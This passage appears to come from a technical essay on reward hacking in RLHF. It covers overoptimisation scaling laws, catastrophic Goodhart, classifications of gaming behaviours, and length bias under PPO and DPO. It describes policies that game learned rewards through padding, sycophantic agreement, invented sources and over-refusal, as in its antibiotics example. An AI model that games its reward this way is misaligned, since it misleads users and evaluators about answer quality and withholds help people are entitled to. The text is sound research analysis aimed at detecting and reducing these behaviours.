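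Real training probably favours surface changes more than this arithmetic suggests. One change to the policy adds bullet points, and the bonus for them, to responses on thousands of prompts, while learning the right solution to one problem may do little for the next. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert offers the intuition that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move. He was explaining how a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings overpowered the other rewards in a 2025 update to GPT-4o. He also calls length the easiest surface feature to over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent results from experiments with DPO and similar methods: smaller models, and models held closer to the base policy, relied more on simple features such as length.

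Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer from the user. They rewarded the model only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every suggestion in a separate test where all of them were wrong. Following the user was a shortcut because it is the same step on every question, whereas each sum needs its own calculation. Since the reward came from an answer key instead of preferences, the result shows how optimisation amplifies agreement but not how raters come to reward it.

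### Tracing the change during training

The covariance rule for the optimal policy compares the start of training with an idealised end. Soubki and colleagues give a version for a single update. Let ω be the factor by which the update multiplies an answer's probability. Then, for a behaviour that one can read off the answer itself,

change in rate over the update = Cov(ω, g)

over the answers of the policy as it stood before the update. Biologists know this as the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait between generations. In the arithmetic experiment, the sum of these covariances over 100 updates closely matched the measured rise in suggestion-following.

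The equation is an identity, so it must hold when computed exactly. The match mainly shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate it. The calculation also requires the updated policy, because ω compares probabilities before and after the update. A developer can therefore use the equation to monitor a training run, but not to forecast what a new reward model will do.

A covariance also doesn't identify its cause. Agreement might spread because the reward model rewards it directly, because agreeable answers are also longer, or because agreeing often happens to be correct, and each case needs a different fix. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research address this problem. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures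 that make a trait more or less common, and verify it empirically on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

The decomposition gives researchers a way to settle arguments about causes. Researchers who disagreed about why a trait had spread have so far mostly exchanged qualitative explanations, and Apollo Research wants to compare and test those explanations against common measurements. Its main concern is misaligned traits in general, and it hopes developers will act on the pressure behind a trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. For padding or flattery, that could mean changing the rating instructions if raters reward the habit, or, if the reward model has confused the habit with something else, collecting comparisons that separate the two.

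### When optimisation goes too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the rise and fall in quality that Stiennon and colleagues had seen in summaries. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and used the gold model's score as the measure of quality.

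They measured how far a policy had moved by d = √KL, where KL is its divergence from the base policy, and fitted one curve for each method:

- Best-of-N: R = d(a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning with PPO: R = d(a − b · log d)

R is the gold score relative to the base policy's. The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce them. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance. The PPO curve turns over more slowly, peaking at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returning to the base policy's level at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

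Larger proxy reward models gave higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance; beyond that, more data helped. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement or damage, so a KL figure that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

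Varying the strength of the KL penalty, β, made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the base policy. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away sooner, much as ending the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings, but it suggests that the penalty limits reward hacking only by limiting how far the policy moves, without making a move of the same size produce better answers.

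Normally distributed error in the learned reward can't explain the fall in quality if the error is independent of quality. If quality, R, is also normally distributed, each extra point of learned reward brings Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(error)) points of quality on average. With equal variances, that is half a point, so quality rises more slowly than learned reward but doesn't fall. For quality to fall, either extreme errors must be more common than in a normal distribution, or answers must earn reward in ways that make them worse, as padding does once it makes the useful part hard to find.

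These curves also can't show any bias that the gold model itself learned from human rankings, such as a bias toward long answers, because the experiment treated the gold model's score as the true measure of quality. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment with a similar limit. Anthropic split its human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. A gap between the two scores reveals flaws specific to one model, but not tastes that the raters share.

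Later work has filled in how the limit depends on data, which Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. While K is smaller than log M, further optimisation pays. Beyond that the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and the policy risks optimising errors. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

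Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used best-of-N and also reweighted sampled answers directly by the exponential of their reward. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that peak quality grows slowly with M. They haven't yet tested human preferences or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

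Performance also rises and then falls when training doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the PPO formula also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall more than any particular equation. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

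### Why a KL penalty can fail completely

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty at least restrained optimization of the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail to do even this if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Very large errors are then rare, but not rare enough, given their size, to be safe.

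The proof works by building a policy that games the reward very seldom and very profitably. It copies the base policy except that, with probability 1/t, it gives an answer whose error exceeds t. Those answers add at least about one point to the average reward, however large t is. What they cost depends on how rare such answers were under the base policy:

| Chance of an error above t, under the base policy | KL cost at t = 100 | KL cost at t = 10,000 |
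| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.036 | 0.0008 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 0.94 | 1.0 |

With the heavy tail, the extra KL divergence needed to gain another point of reward falls towards zero. The same trick can add ten points or a thousand, so no positive β makes the penalty large enough to prevent it. The policy collects unlimited reward while almost all of its answers, and hence its average quality, stay as they were. Someone tracking only KL divergence would see almost no change in the policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

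With light tails, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in reward. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. Their heavy-tail theorem shows that policies with high reward and almost no gain in quality exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Capping the reward also prevents this failure.

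They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by about 0.02 points, far too little to justify the 13 nats of KL divergence it would add (nats are the natural-logarithm units used earlier).

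Tests of two reward models can't rule out the catastrophic case for all others, but they make it look unlikely for ordinary learned rewards. Everyday reward hacking doesn't require heavy-tailed error. In the worked example, the error never exceeds half a point, yet the behaviour still spreads from 30% of answers to 76%.

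## A classification of gaming behaviours

Researchers have classified the ways of gaming a learned reward by different properties, depending on what they needed the classification for. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up a cold faster and asks how long to take them. In a 400-word reply, the policy says the user is absolutely right, recommends a week's course and cites a clinical trial that doesn't exist. Antibiotics don't work against colds, so the answer is wrong as well as padded, agreeable and falsely supported. Five recent classifications each treat this answer differently.

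### How the existing classifications differ

The simplest classification sorts behaviours by what the model visibly does. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into one benchmark for detecting reward hacking, so it needed labels that fitted all of them. It gives each entry one of six labels: output style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering or deception. The antibiotics answer would probably be labelled sycophancy, which would leave out the padding and the invented trial. The scheme is coarse for learned rewards, because most of its categories concern things like hardcoded test results and altered grading code. Its style category currently contains only padding.

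Wang and colleagues sort by the level that the policy exploits. Besides the environment level, they distinguish three:

- Feature-level exploitation uses surface properties that go along with high scores, such as length, politeness and formatting.
- Representation-level exploitation uses shortcuts in the content, such as made-up reasoning that earns the same score as real reasoning.
- Evaluator-level exploitation targets the weaknesses of a particular judge, for example with text that manipulates an AI judge.

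This classification puts the agreement in the antibiotics answer at two levels. The phrase "you're absolutely right" is feature-level, while an argument that supports the user's belief and leaves out the contrary evidence is representation-level. The distinction is useful because Wang and colleagues expect simple penalties to remove the phrase but not the argument. They also describe gaming as escalating through the levels as policies become more capable. I would treat that claim with caution, since one answer can use two levels at once. Quan and colleagues warn against reading their own categories as a scale of severity.

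The most detailed classification has thirteen kinds of deception in five groups. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built it in *HARVE* for a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs of answers, of which 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. In the antibiotics answer, the invented trial resembles their "made-up sources" and the agreement resembles their "user-aligned reasoning", but their rules would exclude the answer because it has several flaws at once. The remaining 419 pairs come from an older benchmark and include answers that are simply wrong or off-topic, so they test for ordinary mistakes as well as weaknesses that a model in training could exploit.

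In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) classify the biases of reward models instead of answers. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues call a bias low-complexity if a single direction in the space of those numbers captures it well enough for a simple correction to work. In the five reward models they tested, biases about length, expressed uncertainty and the order of answer options were low-complexity, while biases toward agreement with the user and the writing style of particular language models were high-complexity. The padding in the antibiotics answer would therefore be a low-complexity problem and the agreement a high-complexity one. This classification helps developers identify which biases may be simple to correct, but it can differ between reward models, since some encode the same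 bias along several directions.

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, ignores the content of answers altogether. The classification compares answers to the same prompt at two points in training and asks whether the learned reward and an outside AI judge's rating went up or down:

| | Judge's rating rises | Judge's rating falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned reward rises | Stable alignment | Reward hacking |
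| Learned reward falls | Proxy under-alignment | Optimisation collapse |

Evaluator gaming is a separate label for cases where the scores of two outside judges change in opposite directions. The antibiotics answer can't be classified without knowing which answer it replaced. If the judge also preferred it to the earlier answer, it counts as stable alignment, even though it includes a false trial.

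The labels for individual answers also look noisy. In Abahana's most aggressive PPO run, 37 of 256 comparisons counted as reward hacking. The other three combinations in the table occurred 26, 27 and 30 times, close to what one would expect if the reward and the rating moved independently. In another 126 comparisons, only one of the two scores moved. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, so larger ones may show a clearer pattern.

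### Sorting by where the unearned reward comes from

To stop a gaming behaviour, a developer needs to know which property of the answer earned the reward. The table below groups gaming behaviours by that property and gives a matched pair to test each one.

| Behaviour | What a judge may take it for | When it is real quality | Matched pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Amount of text:** filler, restating the question | Effort and thoroughness | The extra words add a missing step or a needed fact | The same facts in 100 words and in 200 |
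| **Layout:** headings, bullet points, bold text | Clear organisation | The reader has to follow steps or compare options | The same sentences as a paragraph and as a list |
| **Repeated wording:** stock openings, favourite phrases | Fluency or polish | The task needs fixed wording, as in a legal notice | The same answer with a stock opening and with a fresh one of equal length and tone |
| **Relation to the user:** agreement, compliments | Helpfulness and understanding | The user is right, or the work deserves the praise | The same comments on an essay, with a compliment to its author and with a neutral remark |
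| **Appearance of being right:** certainty, invented sources, jargon | Knowledge | The evidence supports the claim and the certainty | The same wrong answer, stated flatly and with "I'm not entirely sure" |
| **Quirks of a particular judge:** position in a list, a familiar writing style | Whatever that judge favours | Readers and other judges have good reason to prefer it too | The same two answers in both orders |
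| **Appearance of caution:** refusals or disclaimers in place of an answer | Responsibility | The request is dangerous, or the model lacks the information | A useful answer and a refusal, for the same harmless request |

Two of these tests need more care than the others. Agreement is hard to vary by itself, because telling a user "yes" instead of "no" also changes whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues avoid this by finding questions on which the reward model scores the right answer highest, then adding a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt and checking whether the preferred answer changes. Refusals are also hard to isolate. A refusal and an answer differ in almost everything, so the test can show that a reward model makes the wrong choice but not why.

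A quirk, unlike a general bias, is a preference that other judges don't share. Most judges prefer long answers, so that preference is a general bias, but a preference for the first answer shown may be a quirk. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) covers biases in AI judges in more detail, describing twelve types and a method for introducing them into test cases automatically.

### Borderline and combined cases

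Some behaviours fit more than one row. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes models trained on another model's judgements of harmlessness instead of human ones. When overtrained, they added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. These reassurances could have earned reward for their stock wording, their warmth or their length. Replacing them with equally warm sentences in new words would test the effect of the wording, and replacing them with neutral filler of the same length would test the effect of the warmth.

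When an answer is long, confident and agreeable, testing each property separately is not enough, because the properties can reinforce one another. A judge may like confident agreement much more than hesitant agreement. Suppose a plain answer scores 0, and that length alone adds 0.2 points, confidence 0.3 and agreement 0.1, but confidence and agreement together add 0.8 instead of 0.4. An answer with all three properties then scores 1.0. Removing confidence lowers the score by 0.7, removing agreement lowers it by 0.5 and removing length lowers it by 0.2. These losses sum to 1.4, more than the whole score, because the first two both include the 0.4-point bonus for combining confidence and agreement. Scoring all eight versions of the answer, with and without each property, shows how much reward each property earns alone and how much comes from the combination.

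Liu and colleagues looked for such combinations inside reward models. For the flaws that misled each model most, they found the internal direction that separated flawed answers from good ones, and split it into a general style part and a remainder. Removing the style part lowered the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the good answer higher by 0.8 percentage points on average. Removing the remainder raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. The parts may interact, as they conclude, but parts that simply add up could give the same result. A pair counts as fixed only when the order of its two scores flips, and removing just one part may change the scores too little to flip many pairs.

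### Refusals and disclaimers

Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Such a refusal makes the answer worse, but it is gaming only if it earns reward.

A disclaimer that replaces the answer has the same effect as a refusal, while a needless one after a complete answer is mostly padding. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) scores the two separately. Its three AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals (6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries) and somewhat less well on which completed tasks carried a warning.

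There is direct evidence that some reward models overvalue refusals. *RewardBench* (2024) tests them on pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies:

| Reward model | Prefers refusing dangerous requests | Prefers answering harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM 8B | 93.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 93.0% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM 13B | 18.0% | 94.8% |

The Qwen model leans towards refusal whether or not the request is harmful, and UltraRM leans just as clearly towards compliance. Preference data can produce this kind of difference. *RewardBench* also compares two versions of the Zephyr model that differ only in how their developers filtered the data. The version trained without the refusals scored 61.0 on safety, and the other scored 74.3.

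Reward models that appear to favour refusals are partly favouring elaborate style. In *RM-Bench* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter reward model FsfairX preferred answering harmless requests to refusing them in 97% of pairs when the answer had the more elaborate style, but in only 58% when the refusal did. Style doesn't seem to explain the whole preference, though. On the hard version of the benchmark, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, eight reward models chose a plain refusal of a dangerous request 89–98% of the time, but a plain answer to a harmless request only 45–86% of the time. The two sets contain different requests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

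The evidence that disclaimers gain reward is weaker. In each of Liu and colleagues' legal pairs, one response gave a real answer and the other replaced it with disclaimers of about the same length. The eight reward models preferred the real answer in 64–99% of cases, though a policy could exploit the exceptions.

Sources of preference data differ in how they treat refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rate refusals on ethical grounds much more favourably than human users do, but found no such gap for refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of real-time data. Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. In the human data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), refusal hardly affected which response people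 chose. Whether a reward model encourages or discourages refusals could therefore depend on which of these sources it was trained on.

The best evidence that a learned reward made a policy refuse more comes from Anthropic. Its early raters chose the more harmless response, and an evasive reply like "I can't answer that" is always harmless. *Constitutional AI* reports that this probably taught the reward model to favour evasion. When Anthropic told new raters to prefer a thoughtful response over an equally harmless evasive one, the policy's harmlessness rating fell late in training. Anthropic suspected that the policy was becoming more evasive. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic inferred it from the ratings and did not isolate evasiveness with matched pairs.

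When the reward measures only safety, a policy can score well by refusing everything. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) mixes in harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness to prevent this.

Over-refusal also arises without any learned reward. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to supervised fine-tuning in which models learn to associate refusal with harmless phrases that appear in harmful requests. Adding general harmless examples left strong over-refusal, but adding examples built around those phrases reduced it. A high refusal rate in a finished model is therefore weak evidence of gaming, unless refusals of harmless requests rose during reward training and the reward model scores them higher than useful answers.

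## Longer answers

RLHF usually makes answers longer. Researchers noticed this in the early summarisation work but mostly treated it as a side effect of PPO, until *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gain was explained by length. It is hard to judge whether a longer answer is reward hacking, because people often have good reason to want one.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

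Two examples from Singhal and colleagues show that answers can get longer after PPO with or without getting much better. One prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then used more than a hundred words to explain magnetic separation and rule out the other options. Another prompt asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the policy gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it added discomfort, safety, staying in one position and medical conditions, and concluded that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

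Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested how far people share the preference for longer answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval prompts under different instructions, then asked people and GPT-4 Turbo to compare these answers with its ordinary ones. They also had people compare each answer with a GPT-4 Turbo answer from the same 200-word length band.

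| Instruction | People | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Length-controlled win rate | People, same length band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

People chose the concise answers even less often than GPT-4 Turbo did. Some of this preference against concise answers remained when both answers fell in the same length band, but the bands are wide enough to pair a 40-word answer with a 180-word one.

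Hu and colleagues conclude that length-controlled win rates are unreliable because they differ so much from people's choices. This criticism is unfair for most of the table, since the length correction estimates what would happen at equal length, not what people choose when lengths differ. The criticism is stronger for the bottom row, where people preferred those answers 59% of the time even against others of similar length. The correction put them at 49%, so it probably discounted some real quality.

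They explain a judge's rating of an answer as roughly the sum of the answer's desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its entropy, and it usually grows with length. On this view, longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information.

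In two tests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the original answer to a longer version, so it was not judging by length alone. In the first, the longer version was the same answer pasted three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. In the second, the longer version was full of broad, unrelated details but had about the same information mass as the original.

But the sum oversimplifies what people want. In another of their examples, the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The longer answer had more information, but the yes-or-no question didn't call for it. The value of an extra fact depends on the question, and an entropy measure doesn't distinguish useful facts from useless ones.

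Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten open reward models. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. People rank the three the same way, so this doesn't show that the reward models were wrong. The problem arises when a policy is trained against such scores and can write answers of any length.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

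Singhal and colleagues trained policies from Llama-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, on three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by their upvotes on Stack Exchange. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of answers from conversations. A language model wrote one answer in each pair after an instruction to be helpful and the other after an instruction to be unhelpful, and the dataset counts the answer written to be helpful as preferred, without anyone comparing the two.

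For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and optimised a policy against it with PPO. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they used the stratified comparison described earlier, sorting answers into bands of 20 tokens and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. They then repeated the training with a reward based only on length.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
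| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 to 230 | 59 to 94 | 203 to 257 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 27% | 53% |
| Win rate against the starting model: learned reward | 58% | 63% | 58% |
| Win rate: length-only reward | 56% | 64% | 59% |
| Win rate: longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 52% | 57% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained many answers from both the old policy and the new one. With three times the KL penalty, average length rose only to 120 tokens, and the two policies' answers overlapped more in length. The share of the reward gain not due to length was 15% in that run, which is still small.

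The 53% for Stack probably understates how much length mattered. The starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length allowed, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. In any such split, the share attributed to length can also include real improvement.

The length-only reward was

r(y) = 1 − |length(y) / L − 1|

where L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64, and anything longer than the target loses points again. This reward contains no information about whether an answer is correct, relevant or even readable. The resulting policy still beat the starting model about as often as the policy trained on human preferences did. With 500 test prompts, the two-point difference on WebGPT is well within sampling error.

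The judge's preference for long answers can't fully explain the length-only policy's win rate. On WebGPT, that policy's answers averaged 118 tokens. Drawing eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave a higher average, 141 tokens, but a lower win rate, 48%. Removing the KL penalty also lengthened the length-only policy's answers, to 167 tokens, and lowered its win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that the penalty stops the policy from filling space with repetition or other strange text, so it reaches the target length by writing more descriptively.

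The win rates come from AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators that query OpenAI models and are likely to favour length themselves. Singhal and colleagues therefore put more weight on the reward analysis than on the win rates. I think the length-only experiment is strongest as evidence about the evaluation. A developer who saw a win rate of 58% would naturally credit the human preferences, but a reward based only on length, with no human preferences, would have produced almost the same win rate.

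### Why balancing the data wasn't enough

Longer answers win slightly more than half of comparisons, so the simplest remedy is to remove the imbalance from the training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. They then measured how well reward models trained on the remaining pairs predicted the preferred answer, and how strongly the models' scores correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt.

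| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the standard reward model | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, standard | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Accuracy fell by seven to nine points on every dataset. Some loss is expected if longer answers still win more often in the test pairs, because a model that ignores length can't use it to predict the winner. On WebGPT, though, the balanced reward model was only slightly more accurate than chance, which suggests that the standard one had learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy by seven points but barely reduced the correlation.

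On Stack, answers from policies trained against the balanced reward models shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat the standard PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, they averaged 82 tokens and won only 44% of the time. The Stack result is encouraging, especially as the simulated judge probably favoured the longer answers, but balancing alone clearly isn't a general solution.

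To find out why the preference for longer answers was so persistent, the researchers tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs, which means the reward model never learned to tell the two answers apart. When it became confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and its most confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter one. The reward model seems to rely on length when preferences are hard to learn, so a small imbalance in the data can have a large effect on the scores.

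If that is right, it should help to give the reward model something else that is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues added artificial pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to some unrelated prompt. These pairs teach relevance and don't target length. The correlation between reward and length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The policies still gave longer answers than the starting model.

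Reward models trained in the ordinary way still favor longer answers, even with newer preference data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between reward and length for a standard Bradley-Terry model, on a dataset it describes as having no explicit preference for length.

### Reward models that now penalise length

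Several leading reward models have the opposite problem. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by measuring how often each scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. They had a small Llama model solve each problem up to 100 times, then kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer.

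| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

OpenAssistant's older DeBERTa reward model has the well-known bias toward longer answers. Its scores separate correct from incorrect mathematics solutions only when the correct one is longer, not when the two are about the same length.

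The four newer models do much better on concise solutions, but lose between 8 and 25 points when the correct solution is verbose. For AllenAI's model, the share of problems on which a short wrong solution scores higher than the correct one rises from 19% to 44%. A policy trained on such a reward could gain by showing less working, even if this made it somewhat less accurate.

Fein and colleagues attribute this overcorrection to the way developers curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare the same reward model with and without curation. The rewritten solutions may also read worse, since a small model stretched them to two or three times their length. A good judge might reasonably lower their scores for that, but shouldn't lower them so much that a wrong answer wins. Fein and colleagues also allow a reward model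 to be sensitive to length, as long as length doesn't decide between a right answer and a wrong one.

The verbose solution is as correct as the shorter one and adds little information, but uses nearly three times as many words. Under Hu and colleagues' two-part breakdown, its score should therefore hardly change. DeBERTa rewards the extra words themselves, while the newer models penalise low information density so heavily that the penalty sometimes outweighs correctness.

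A single correlation between reward and length can hide this. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rise with length on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, where its rank correlation is 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. A developer who looked only at that figure might try to suppress length further and make the mathematics problem worse.

Remedies for length bias have also overcorrected on prompts where people want more detail. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bu and colleagues on two remedies, one of which was balancing the data by length. Both weakened the link between reward and length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

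### Length growth under DPO

DPO also lengthens answers, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Singhal and colleagues found that it raised average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues studied this growth on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the Reddit summaries, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The DPO policies nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the training data. A smaller β made the answers even longer.

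Answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy quickly exploited the judge's bias toward length and then failed to learn subtler features of the preferences.

"Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization" traces the growth in answer length under DPO to answers unlike those in the preference data. DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), showed little or no correlation with length on the answers in that data. On answers that the trained policy wrote itself, length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward. Checking the implicit reward only on held-out preference pairs would therefore have missed the problem.

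However, part of that correlation comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. The log-ratio for an answer is a sum over its tokens. When the policy writes the answer, each token adds a non-negative amount on average, because that average is a KL divergence. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit reward, whether or not the policy has learned to favor length. The 30–46% figure is better evidence of how the implicit reward behaves on new text than of what the policy learned from the preference data.

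The same sum makes DPO sensitive to length during training. DPO widens the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio of a 200-token answer rises by 2 and that of a 100-token answer by 1, before multiplying by β. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that the DPO objective has this sensitivity. A version of DPO that reduces it cut output length by 10–40% and improved performance, so at least some of the extra text had been unnecessary.

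Longer answers don't mean that DPO failed to improve the models. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, on AlpacaEval and on their own version of it with reference answers of similar length:

| Model size | Average length, in words | Gain in AlpacaEval win rate | Gain against answers of similar length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 204 to 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
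| 13 billion | 193 to 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 184 to 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain remained. The comparison is rough because the reference answers differ between the two benchmarks, but it suggests a much larger real improvement than the WebGPT experiment did.

### Length in reasoning training

Answers also get longer when the reward comes from an answer key. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on example answers, wrote steadily longer solutions during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. That probably explains some of the growth, since harder problems need more steps and a reward for correct answers favours solutions that include them. The loss function, the quantity that training minimises, can also lengthen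 answers even when the reward doesn't favour length.

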